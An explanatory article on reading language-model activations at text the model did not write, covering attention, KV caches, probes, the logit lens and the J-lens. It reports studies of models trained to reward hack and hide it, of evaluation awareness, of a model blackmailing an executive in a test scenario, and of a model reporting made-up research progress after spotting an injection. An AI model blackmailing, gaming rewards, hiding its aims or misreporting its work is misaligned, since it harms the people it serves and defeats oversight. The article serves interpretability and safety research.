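# Reading a Language Model's Activations at Text It Did Not Write

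## What does a language model compute at a token it did not write?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of it. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT write by repeating this step. Software picks one piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The text given to the network, called its context, usually has more than one author. In a coding session, most of the context may be the user's files and the output of commands, with the model's own words in between.

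The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns text into probabilities. Interpretability researchers study them to find out what a model represents internally, sometimes while it processes text it did not write. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that flag suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an instruction planted by an attacker in material the model will retrieve. Interpreting such activations requires knowing what the network does with words that came from somebody else. The network processes them exactly as it processes its own words, with no separate mode for reading.

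### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before the network runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A token's position is its place in the sequence. The network has a separate set of activations for each position, so "the activations at a token" means the activations at its position.

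Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next stage as a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. Both parts take their input from a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and add their results back into it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the token's embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. It holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers. Newer accounts give the same description, including the review *Understanding AI from the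 Inside* (2026), which, like most of them, sets aside a normalization step that rescales the vector between layers.

The stream's contents change with depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the vector at the first layer as encoding little more than the identity of the current token, and the vector at the last layer as a prediction of the next one. A fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns that last vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In "The soup was too salty", the vector at "salty" represents that word at the first layer and what is likely to follow it at the last.

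### Attention and the key-value cache

Information travels from one position to another only through attention. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. From the stream $h_i$ at each position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at position $i$ and before, converts the matches into weights $A_{ij}$, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream:

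$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_{\,j \le i}\,(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $W_O$ is a matrix of learned weights (real implementations also rescale the dot products). Most of what follows depends on the condition $j \le i$, which *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also builds into its update rule. Under this condition, a head at position $i$ takes information only from that position and earlier ones. A change at one token can therefore alter the activations at that token and later ones, but not at earlier ones.

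Later text doesn't change earlier keys and values, so software can store them in a key-value cache (KV cache) and reuse them. The network then processes only the newest token and attends to the saved keys and values of everything before it. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Equivalence* that this is mathematically equivalent to recomputing the whole context at every step. Anything the network carries over from a pasted document into its own later words passes through these keys and values.

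### The kinds of inserted text

Inserted text is any text in the context that the model under study did not sample at that position. Kinds of inserted text differ in who supplies the words and how the context labels them.

| Kind | Who supplies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or user turn | Developer, user, or a program in that role | A question, a pasted article |
| Tool result | Software that the model called | Search results, command output |
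| Role marker | The chat template | The special token that opens the user's turn |
| Prefill | User or experimenter, inside the model's turn | The first words of a reply |
| Edited reasoning | Experimenter, inside the model's reasoning | A changed number in a calculation |
| Another model's transcript | A different model, under the assistant label | Replies by Qwen that Llama receives as its own |
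| Filler | Experimenter | A row of dots before the answer |

A conversation reaches the network as one long sequence. Formatting code called the chat template adds role markers, special tokens that show where the system, the user, a tool or the assistant begins. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open family of models, describes a template that also writes an empty system block when a conversation has no system message, so that nothing a user controls can occupy that slot. The released version fills the block with a short default prompt, so a user who types a single question also sends text that neither the user nor the model wrote. Anthropic's interface for developers also adds text for a few of its Claude models. After each tool call, it adds the number of tokens Claude Sonnet 4.6 has left, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*.

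Role labels affect a model's behavior even when the words stay the same. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) compared two ways of presenting the same history of messages and tool results to three Qwen models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models scored about 6 to 8 percent higher on a multi-turn test of tool use when each message had its proper role label than when the entire history was pasted into a single user turn.

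The word "prefill" has two meanings. In Anthropic's API documentation, it means ending a request with a partial message in the assistant's role, so that the model's reply continues directly from those words. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended the technique for skipping preambles or forcing a format such as JSON; some models no longer accept it and return an error. Engineers who run models on servers use "prefill" for the phase in which the network processes all the prompt's tokens together and fills the cache before it starts to generate. All inserted text goes through that phase, including user messages. It is clearer to call the phase "prompt processing" and keep "prefill" for text that somebody else writes in the assistant's role.

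A model's reasoning is harder to edit on commercial systems. Many recent models write a chain of thought before they answer, and Anthropic attaches a cryptographic signature to its models' reasoning and rejects requests in which it has been altered. Researchers who want to edit reasoning will therefore mostly need to use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or have access inside a lab.

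### Why the source of a token leaves no mark

Suppose a model's reply so far reads "The soup was too", and the network gives "hot" a probability of 0.7 of coming next, "salty" 0.2 and "cold" 0.1. In one run, the software draws the next word at random and gets "salty". In another, an experimenter ignores the probabilities and types "salty". From then on the two runs are the same, because in both cases the network receives only the vocabulary number of "salty".

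The random draw that selects each token happens outside the network. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sampling as a step applied to the model's output, in which software turns that output into a probability distribution and selects a token. The network then receives that token as input like any other, with no record of the draw.

The rest follows layer by layer. Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $h_{\ell,t}$ for the residual stream there after layer $\ell$. At the bottom, $h_{0,t}$ depends on the token $x_t$ and, in some models, on its position number. Each layer then computes $h_{\ell,t}$ from $h_{\ell-1,1}, \dots, h_{\ell-1,t}$, since attention never looks ahead. If those vectors depend on nothing except the tokens up to $t$, then neither does $h_{\ell,t}$, and by repeating the argument up the stack one gets, for fixed weights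 and every layer,

$$h_{\ell,t} = F_\ell(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t).$$

The author of $x_t$ is not an input to this function, so the network runs the same computation at a pasted token as at any other. It builds a representation of the token in its context, computes keys and values for later positions to use, and predicts the next token. In the middle of a pasted document, nobody uses that prediction because the next token is already there.

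This also applies to a model's own earlier replies. Applications generally send the whole conversation to the model with each new message, so by the second turn the first reply is part of the prompt. If the tokens before that reply are unchanged, the network computes the same activations over the reply as when it wrote it. The same property lets an experimenter swap a passage, rerun the model, and attribute the difference to the swap.

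A network can still infer who wrote a text, but only from the tokens. A role marker may label the text, and the style may or may not resemble the model's own. The network can also compare each token with the one it predicted, because attention at position $t$ can read traces of that prediction in the keys and values at position $t-1$. These traces reflect an incomplete prediction, since layer $\ell$ reads the output of layer $\ell-1$ at earlier positions, and no later position reads the output of the final layer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) presents evidence that models trained as assistants recognize their own text, but leaves open which of these cues they use.

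All of the cues can mislead. Someone can write in a model's style and place the words under the assistant's label, and an improbable word may be one the model sampled by chance.

### Where the equality fails in practice

The argument assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order changes with the number of requests a server handles at once. The order can also depend on whether the model processes a token as part of a prompt or during one-at-a-time generation, so the computation at a pasted token can differ in this one respect from the computation at a sampled one.

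The differences are small, but they can change the model's output. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. With exact arithmetic, all the answers would have matched, but there were 80 different ones. They were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the team rewrote the routines to keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

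Chodavarapu and Xu tested generation with and without the cache on three older models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. With 32-bit numbers, both methods produced identical tokens, which supports the claim that they are mathematically the same. The 16-bit results are hard to accept as reported. They report that all 31,500 pairs of runs diverged, with a mean KL divergence (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions) above 10, yet a separate comparison in the same preprint puts it near 0.1, with about 1 percent of tokens changed. Rounding alone is unlikely to produce the larger figure, and the Feynman answers, which were identical for 102 tokens, also suggest a smaller effect. Rounding noise is usually negligible when reading an activation at a given token. It matters more when comparing whole continuations, because it can change which of two almost equally likely words the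 model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

Activations differ much more when the preceding tokens have changed without anyone noticing, most likely because the model's reasoning is missing. Anthropic keeps a model's earlier thinking in the context by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models and for Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models. For older Opus and Sonnet models, and for Haiku models up to 4.5, it removes the thinking once the turn is over. Thinking can also be lost when a user edits a conversation. For some accounts, Anthropic now refuses requests in which anything before a thinking passage has changed, unless the user agrees to drop that passage. If a model works through a long sum and answers "4,182", the digits follow from the calculation and are close to certain as it writes them. When the answer comes back in the next turn without the calculation, the same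 digits follow only the question and are much harder to predict, so the model's activations over its own answer are different.

Tokenization can also cause a mismatch. A model sometimes generates a word as several tokens when the tokenizer would encode the whole word as one. If the text is tokenized again for replay, the model receives a different token sequence from the one it generated, even though the text is identical.

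Finally, researchers sometimes change activations directly, for example by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model is writing or by overwriting part of its cache. The model's output then depends on a change that does not appear in the transcript. If they later feed the transcript back without that change, the activations will differ from those of the original run, even though the tokens are identical.

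### The offset by one, and how to measure a mismatch

The network predicts token $t$ at position $t-1$ but can react to it only from position $t$ onward, because until then the token is not in its input. In the soup example, the network predicts "hot" at the word "too", and any effect of getting "salty" instead begins at "salty". With a longer insertion, the network makes its prediction for the first inserted word at the word before it, and the software draws the model's own first word from the prediction made at the last inserted token.

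Two quantities describe how well a word fits. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it:

$$S_t = -\ln p_{t-1}(x_t)$$

The entropy is the average surprise that the network's own distribution implies, taken over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$H_{t-1} = -\sum_v p_{t-1}(v)\,\ln p_{t-1}(v)$$

With natural logarithms the unit of both is the nat. If "hot", "salty" and "cold" are the only candidates, the numbers are these:

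| Next word | Probability | Surprise | Probability × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| salty | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| cold | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.23 |
| Entropy (sum) | | | 0.80 |

The entropy of the model's next-word prediction is available at "too", before the next word is chosen. Surprise also depends on what that word is, so the network cannot represent it until one position later. An outside analyst can compute both for every token of a pasted text from a single pass, because the model makes a prediction at each position even when the prediction isn't used to generate text.

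If the software samples in proportion to the probabilities, surprise will on average equal entropy, here 0.80 nats. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore measure how far a word departs from expectation as $(S-H)/H$, which is about −0.56 for "hot", 1.01 for "salty" and 1.87 for "cold". One "cold" is very little evidence that the model didn't write the text, since the model would write it one time in ten. A whole paragraph with surprise well above entropy is much better evidence. A low score is weaker evidence that the model did write the text. Software that always picks the most likely word would score low, since it would write "hot" every time with a surprise of 0.36, but so would a famous poem that a human wrote and the model has memorized.

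Researchers borrow the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy is its rule for choosing the next token. Text is on-policy if the model would plausibly produce it in that context, and off-policy if it would not. This distinction is a matter of degree, and it is not the same as the distinction between generated and inserted text. If someone pastes a model's own answer back after the same question, the answer is inserted text but still on-policy.

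Whether text is on-policy also depends on what comes before it. Asvin G. and Lindsey took the words "Haggis is" from the start of a model's answer to a request to describe haggis, where the words are on-policy. They then placed the same words after a prompt that asked the model to think of any food and explain why it is interesting. The words count as off-policy there, because the model would probably have picked another dish.

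## How are activations read at inserted text, and at which position?

A 500-token document passing through a 64-layer network produces 32,000 residual-stream vectors, one for every token at every layer. To read them, a researcher has to choose a few vectors and a method for turning each one into a number or a list of words. Four common methods are the linear probe, projection onto a difference of means, the logit lens and the J-lens. All four work the same way at inserted and generated tokens, because the vectors depend only on the tokens.

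One pass over the formatted conversation produces the vectors. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) describes the same procedure for text the model wrote itself. The model generates a reply, and a second pass over the prompt and reply together produces the vectors. The study starts at the last token of the prompt. This token belongs to the role marker, not the user's message, because the chat template has already opened the assistant's turn. Another study could use "last prompt token" to mean the user's final word.

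### Probes and differences of means

A linear probe is a small classifier. The researcher gathers activations $h$ from examples that have some property and examples that lack it, then fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

comes out near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second. On new text, $p$ is the probe's estimate that the property is present.

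In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect when a model recognizes that a prompt is a test. They ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B on 800 benchmark prompts and used another language model to mark the sentences in its reasoning that mentioned being tested. They used the activation just before each marked sentence as a positive example and took negative examples from similar sentences in reasoning that never mentioned a test.

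Projection onto a difference of means needs labels too, but no fitting. The researcher averages the activations of each group, subtracts one average from the other, and measures how far a new activation extends in that direction:

$$d = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad s = \frac{h \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Donnelly and colleagues built one of their directions from sixteen pairs of short prompts taken from earlier work, using the activations at the colon that ended each prompt. In one pair, one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. A direction built this way picks up everything that differs between the two groups of prompts, which here includes the word "evaluator".

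Both methods are correlational. They show that activations differ between the groups, but the network may not use the difference. To test whether it does, a researcher can add the direction to the residual stream and see whether the output changes. Donnelly and colleagues did this with a copy of Qwen3.5-27B that they had trained to print the section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without saying so in its reasoning. On WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, adding the sixteen-pair direction raised the share of answers containing the sign from 14.8 to 37.5 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.9 percent.

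The same direction was useless for predicting which answers would contain the sign. Donnelly and colleagues measured prediction by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Just before the model began its reasoning, the direction's AUC on WildChat was 0.477. Adding a direction can therefore influence a behavior even if the direction predicts that behavior poorly when nothing is added.

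A probe or a projection measures only what its labels define. If a pasted email makes the network represent something that nobody labeled, the score won't show it.

### The logit lens and the J-lens

The two lenses translate an activation into the model's vocabulary, so the researcher needs no labels and doesn't have to name the property in advance.

The logit lens, which *U-Space* (2026) traces to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, applies the last step of the network to a vector from the middle of it:

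$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's final normalization. The calculation treats the layers after $\ell$ as if they changed nothing, an approximation that is reasonable near the top of the network but poor lower down. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that a layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding.

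Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to correct for this. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. In this case, each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream per small change in one number at layer $\ell$. The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

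They compute $J_\ell$ once per model. They run the model over a thousand ordinary text sequences of 128 tokens, work backward from the final layer to get the derivatives, and average these over positions and then over sequences. Reading an activation afterward takes one matrix multiplication and the usual unembedding.

The logit lens and the J-lens can rank the same words differently. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "clean" and the second as the score for "danger". Suppose also that the activation at the word "bleach" is (1, 0). If we ignore normalization, the logit lens gives "clean" a score of 1 and "danger" a score of 0. If the later layers, on average, turn one unit of the first number into 0.2 of the first and 0.9 of the second, the J-lens gives "clean" 0.2 and "danger" 0.9.

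The average covers later positions $t'$ as well as the current one, which matters for inserted text because activations in the middle of a user's message affect the reply only through later positions. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations. They also wrote the start of its reply, in which it claimed to have noticed one. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which was already among the top J-lens words at a comma in the user's message.

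The J-lens is causal in a limited sense because it uses derivatives to estimate, to a first approximation, what an activation tends to make the model say across many contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the averaged Jacobian to the best possible linear readout and works out how nonlinearity and non-Gaussian activations make the two differ. Showing that an activation caused a particular output still requires an intervention. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer. They replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with a "Rugby" component of equal size, and the model answered "Rugby".

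They also compared lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six, though only slightly on two. A third method, the tuned lens, fits a linear map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. It did worst because it tended to give the answer instead of the intermediate concept. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depended on first identifying Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the way up the network, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

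The J-lens has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an executive, the lens produced only the fragment "black". To recover the whole word, Gurnee and colleagues went back to a difference of means, this time between passages leading up to "blackmail" and passages leading up to other words, and corrected for how much activations normally vary in each direction. A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders or from a statement that something isn't a spider. Decoders that describe an activation in sentences can express such relations, but they need more computation and are more likely to add unsupported details.

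In roughly the first third of the network, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Even in the middle layers, a word's absence from the readout is only weak evidence that the activations lack the corresponding information. For example, sentences in the past tense moved a probe for tense by about six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

### One token or the whole span

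Whatever the method, it gives one result per position, and an inserted passage has many positions. Take a projection that measures danger and a pasted instruction of four tokens, "Add the bleach now", which score 0.1, 0.2, 1.9 and 0.3. The passage needs a single score, and there are several ways to get one:

| Rule | Score | Verdict at threshold 0.5 | Verdict at threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.625 | Dangerous | Safe |
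| Maximum | 1.9 | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Last token | 0.3 | Safe | Safe |

The activations are the same in every row. A report that "the probe fired on the inserted text" means little unless it also gives the rule and the threshold.

The choice between the mean and the maximum matters more for longer text. If the same four tokens sit in a 400-token document whose other tokens all score 0.2, the mean drops to about 0.20 and no longer reveals the bleach. The maximum is still 1.9, but it produces more false alarms as text gets longer. If each harmless token has a 1 percent chance of crossing the threshold and the errors are independent, a harmless passage of four tokens has about a 4 percent chance of a false alarm, and one of 400 tokens has about a 98 percent chance. A threshold chosen on short prompts therefore can't be reused on long documents without adjustment.

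The last token is the only position that can draw on the whole span. Averaging may therefore mix in positions that carry little of the span's meaning, such as "Add" in the bleach example. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found a pattern consistent with this in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They then scored how well the similarities between the captions' activations matched a vision model's similarities between the images, with 1 being a perfect match. Averaging over the prompt's tokens did no better than taking a single token near its end. Averaging over the 128 generated tokens did better than any single one of them, and scored 0.410 against 0.184 for the averaged prompt.

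Averaging worked on the 128 generated tokens because they came after the caption and spelled out its content at length, so many positions each held part of it. Pasting the same tokens after the same prompt would produce the same activations and the same 0.410, so it doesn't matter that the model generated them. A long pasted report might therefore behave more like the generated description than like the short prompt. However, the measure concerns the overall meaning of a caption, and averaging could still hide a property that shows up at one word.

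Gurnee and colleagues trained a decoder for Claude Haiku 4.5 that expresses activations as short phrases. At most tokens, the phrases read like upcoming text, but at periods, line breaks and the tags that close a message, they often read like comments on the situation. The difference probably comes from the activations, because the decoder's training did not distinguish the two kinds of position. A researcher who skips punctuation may therefore discard some of the most informative positions.

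### The marker before the reply

The marker that opens the assistant's turn comes after everything the user inserted and before anything the model writes. Its tokens are the same in every conversation, so a difference between two readings there can't come from the token at that position.

Donnelly and colleagues measured how well readings at eleven positions, from the first token of the user's message to the sixteenth token of the response, predicted the section sign. They used four sets of prompts and reported the median AUC. Their best difference-of-means direction, built from the marked reasoning sentences, scored 0.508 at the user's last token, 0.661 at the end of the assistant marker, 0.609 at the start of the reasoning, and 0.516 a quarter of the way through the reasoning. The J-lens and a decoder that answers questions about activations also did best at the marker.

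None of these scores is good enough to rely on. For each position, the team had chosen the layer that worked best on separate data from the original model, and choosing among 64 layers can raise the score of a direction that measures nothing relevant. To check for this, they applied the same selection to twelve neutral directions. At the assistant marker, the 95th percentile of the neutral scores was 0.692, above the best real direction's median of 0.661. That real direction reached 0.794 on WildChat but was no better than chance on two of the four sets.

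The J-lens results depended heavily on which words the team counted. A long list of evaluation words, minus a list of deployment words, scored 0.717. The words "fictional" and "simulation", measured against unrelated nouns, scored 0.531. That two-word list was modeled on one by Gurnee and colleagues. The longer list was the best of 22 variants on the same test data, so its score is probably somewhat too high.

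Readings taken before the relevant text can serve as a check, because a readout that already works there is measuring something else. On the BBH benchmark, the best direction scored 0.979 at the first token of the user's message, before the model had received the task. The BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the section sign with an AUC of 0.973.

### Reading at an inserted "I"

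A researcher can also supply the first word of the reply, right after the marker. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack, meaning to earn credit on coding tasks by cheating. They compared four checkpoints, or saved stages of training. The first was a clean baseline. The second had trained on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat, the third had also gone through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and the fourth had then received safety training.

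The team gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test the code had to pass. Across the middle layers, the team counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared among the top ten J-lens words. They counted at the colon after "Assistant" and at an "I" they had written as the first word of the reply. They also averaged the count over the first 20 tokens of a reply the model wrote itself.

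The count of deception words was highest at the inserted "I". The baseline had essentially none there, while the other three checkpoints had many on both kinds of prompt. The synthetic documents alone were enough to produce these words. Reinforcement learning made the signal stronger, and safety training weakened it without removing it. When the prompt asked for a function to validate credit card numbers, the words near the top included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the three altered checkpoints, and "code", "request" and "prompt" in the baseline.

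Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the signal peaks at "I" because the disposition is tied to the model's identity. On this reading, training gave the model a lasting tendency that is easier to detect at a word referring to the speaker. But the "I" could also help create the state being measured. A coding reply might otherwise open with a line of code or "Here is". After "I", the model has to continue with a sentence about itself, and a model trained on documents about cheating may be more inclined to mention cheating there. The J-lens measures which words an activation disposes the model to say, so a change in the likely reply would directly affect the measurement.

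The word "I" doesn't produce deception readings by itself, since the clean baseline received the same "I" and showed almost none. The altered training is necessary for these readings, but this doesn't establish whether the state exists before the "I". Only the reading at the colon, just before the "I", bears on that question, and the signal there was weaker.

The lower average over the model's own 20 tokens is hard to interpret because it is a mean compared with a reading at a single position. If two of the 20 tokens carried the signal at full strength and the rest carried none, the average would be a tenth of the peak. The interpretation also depends on how often the model would have begun its reply with "I" without the insertion. When it does, the activation is the same as at the inserted "I". If it does so in only one coding reply out of fifty, the reading describes a rare kind of reply.

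Results from another model in the same paper give some support to the idea of a standing disposition. Its trainers taught it to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 J-lens words even when the user asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a baseline model, or in this model when it was read with the logit lens. The reward-hacking model's disposition was narrower, since its deception words didn't appear on prompts unrelated to coding.

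The experiment used only one inserted word, so it can't separate the two explanations. Inserting other openings, such as "Here" or "The", would show whether the signal needs a reference to the speaker. A stronger test would remove the deception directions at the colon and check whether the model's code changes with no inserted text. The distinction matters a great deal for claims about what the model represented when it had read only the user's request. It matters less for screening, because the inserted "I" separated altered models from a clean one whichever explanation is correct.

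## Does a readout show the text itself or the model's response to it?

Suppose a user pastes the sentence "Dad is terrified of the dog next door, and it just got out." A researcher has a projection for fear, built from frightening and calm passages, and it scores 1.9 at the word "out". At least four things could produce that score:

| What the score may reflect | In this sentence | An edit that removes it |
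|---|---|---|
| The words themselves | "terrified" | Replace "terrified of" with "white as a sheet because of" |
| A prediction of what follows | The next sentence probably describes a panic or an attack | Begin with "This story ends well" |
| The state of a person in the text | Dad's fear | Write that Dad is pretending to be terrified |
| The model's own assessment | Somebody could get hurt | Change the dog to a puppy |

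An assessment here means a judgment about the situation that suits the model's role in the conversation, such as a danger that an assistant would warn about. It doesn't have to involve any feeling. The edits in the table don't change the assessment alone, since a puppy also makes an attack less likely and so changes the prediction.

Predictions and assessments are especially hard to separate in a chat, where the model's reply follows the user's message. The J-lens ranks words the model is disposed to produce, so a high rank for "dangerous" at a word in the user's message may reflect an assessment that something is dangerous, a prediction that the reply will describe it as dangerous, or both.

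### Assessments at user messages and tool results

The best evidence that a readout can show the model's assessment of a text comes from a pair of messages about Tylenol in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The user reports taking either 1,000 mg, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and adds "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the top J-lens words in the post-trained Claude model were "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the smaller dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one. In the base model, which is the network before the post-training that turns it into an assistant, the top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

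The word at that position is the same in both messages, and the user describes relief, which is nearly the opposite of alarm. The user's next word is "gone", so the readout isn't a prediction of that word either, but it could still be a prediction of the model's reply.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in nine prompts where the user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. They recorded the best J-lens rank reached by any of the words "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy". The best rank was at the top in both models during the reply, but during the user's message it was higher in the post-trained model than in the base model. This is weaker evidence of an assessment than the Tylenol pair, because "grief" and "loss" also describe the user, and either could be the word that set the best rank.

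Ten prompts about hazards, such as sanding old paint without a respirator, gave the same result with words like "toxic" and "warning". So did seven prompts that asked the model to think of an item and not reveal it yet. In the post-trained model, the item it later named was already at or near the top of the J-lens during the request, but this was typically not so in the base model. In these seven prompts, the readout is a prediction of the model's own answer, not an assessment. A difference between the two models therefore doesn't show whether a readout reflects an assessment or a prediction.

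There is less evidence on tool results. In one audit, an automated tester told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, then returned fabricated results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Inside those results, the J-lens ranked "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison" highly. "Fraud" might describe the alleged conduct, but "injection" is hard to explain that way. In its reply, the model left out the results and reported made-up research progress instead. Gurnee and colleagues say it left them out because it had identified a prompt injection. They don't report a base-model comparison for this case, or a test of whether removing those words' directions would have changed the reply.

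The team ran such a test on a blackmail scenario. Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens early in the prompt. When the team removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning fell from 71 to 3 percent. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model's assessment that the scenario was fake therefore influenced its behavior. But the team removed the directions at every position, including the model's own reasoning, so the effect can't be attributed to the activations at the emails alone.

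### A dictated sentence

A sentence that the user dictates and the model writes out falls between inserted and generated text, because the model samples every token but the user chose the words. If a readout at those words is about something unrelated to the sentence, the words can't explain it.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to write "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", "orange" was the top J-lens word across a range of layers. Words such as "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking" also appeared. In the last layers the top word became "edly", the rest of the word the model was writing. When they instructed the model to work out 3² − 2, the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" at successively later layers. With no instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared.

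In a further control, the prompt mentioned the target without telling the model to think about it. The target still appeared on most trials, only a little less often than with the instruction. The rate was about the same when the prompt told the model not to think about the target, but much lower when the prompt called the target irrelevant to the task. Most of the effect therefore seems to be priming by an earlier word, though the model seems to have some limited control. The same priming could affect readouts at inserted text, which may reflect a word from much earlier in the context.

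The team also looked for signs that the model registered its failure to suppress a thought. For each of 40 concepts, they told the model not to think about it while copying the sentence. Words beginning with "fail" reached the J-lens top five on 93 percent of trials in the post-trained model and 17 percent in the base model. "Damn" did so on 82 and 30 percent, respectively. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model monitoring itself, but acknowledge that the instruction alone might produce these words.

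In another experiment, probes tracked the actual properties of a text, while the J-lens at the same tokens tracked what the model had been told to imagine about it. The model received a JavaScript function and an instruction to imagine it was written in Python. "Python" rose in the J-lens, but a difference-of-means probe for Python code stayed near its baseline. The team had removed from the probe the part that the J-lens reads. They tested four properties this way, including verb tense and capitalization. The instruction typically raised the J-lens score by several standard deviations but moved the probes by about one or less, while text that really had the property moved the probes by three to six.

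### Whose belief or emotion is it?

Text often contains other people's opinions, which makes it difficult to read a model's own beliefs from its activations. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what a model represents as true without labeled examples. The researcher takes a yes-or-no question, appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and reads the activations at the appended answers. Both answers are inserted text. After subtracting each group's average, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes", the researcher trains a probe to minimize

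$$L = \big[p_{+} - (1 - p_{-})\big]^2 + \min(p_{+},\, p_{-})^2$$

where $p_{+}$ and $p_{-}$ are its outputs for the two copies. The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 every time.

Truth satisfies both conditions, since exactly one of the two answers is correct, but other properties satisfy them too. Suppose the question is whether a film review is positive, and the prompt adds that Alice thinks it is. A probe that gives 1 to the answer Alice would choose and 0 to the other also has a loss of zero, whether or not Alice is right. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues showed that methods of this kind can recover a character's opinion instead of the correct answer. In such cases, the probe may be detecting a belief that someone in the text holds.

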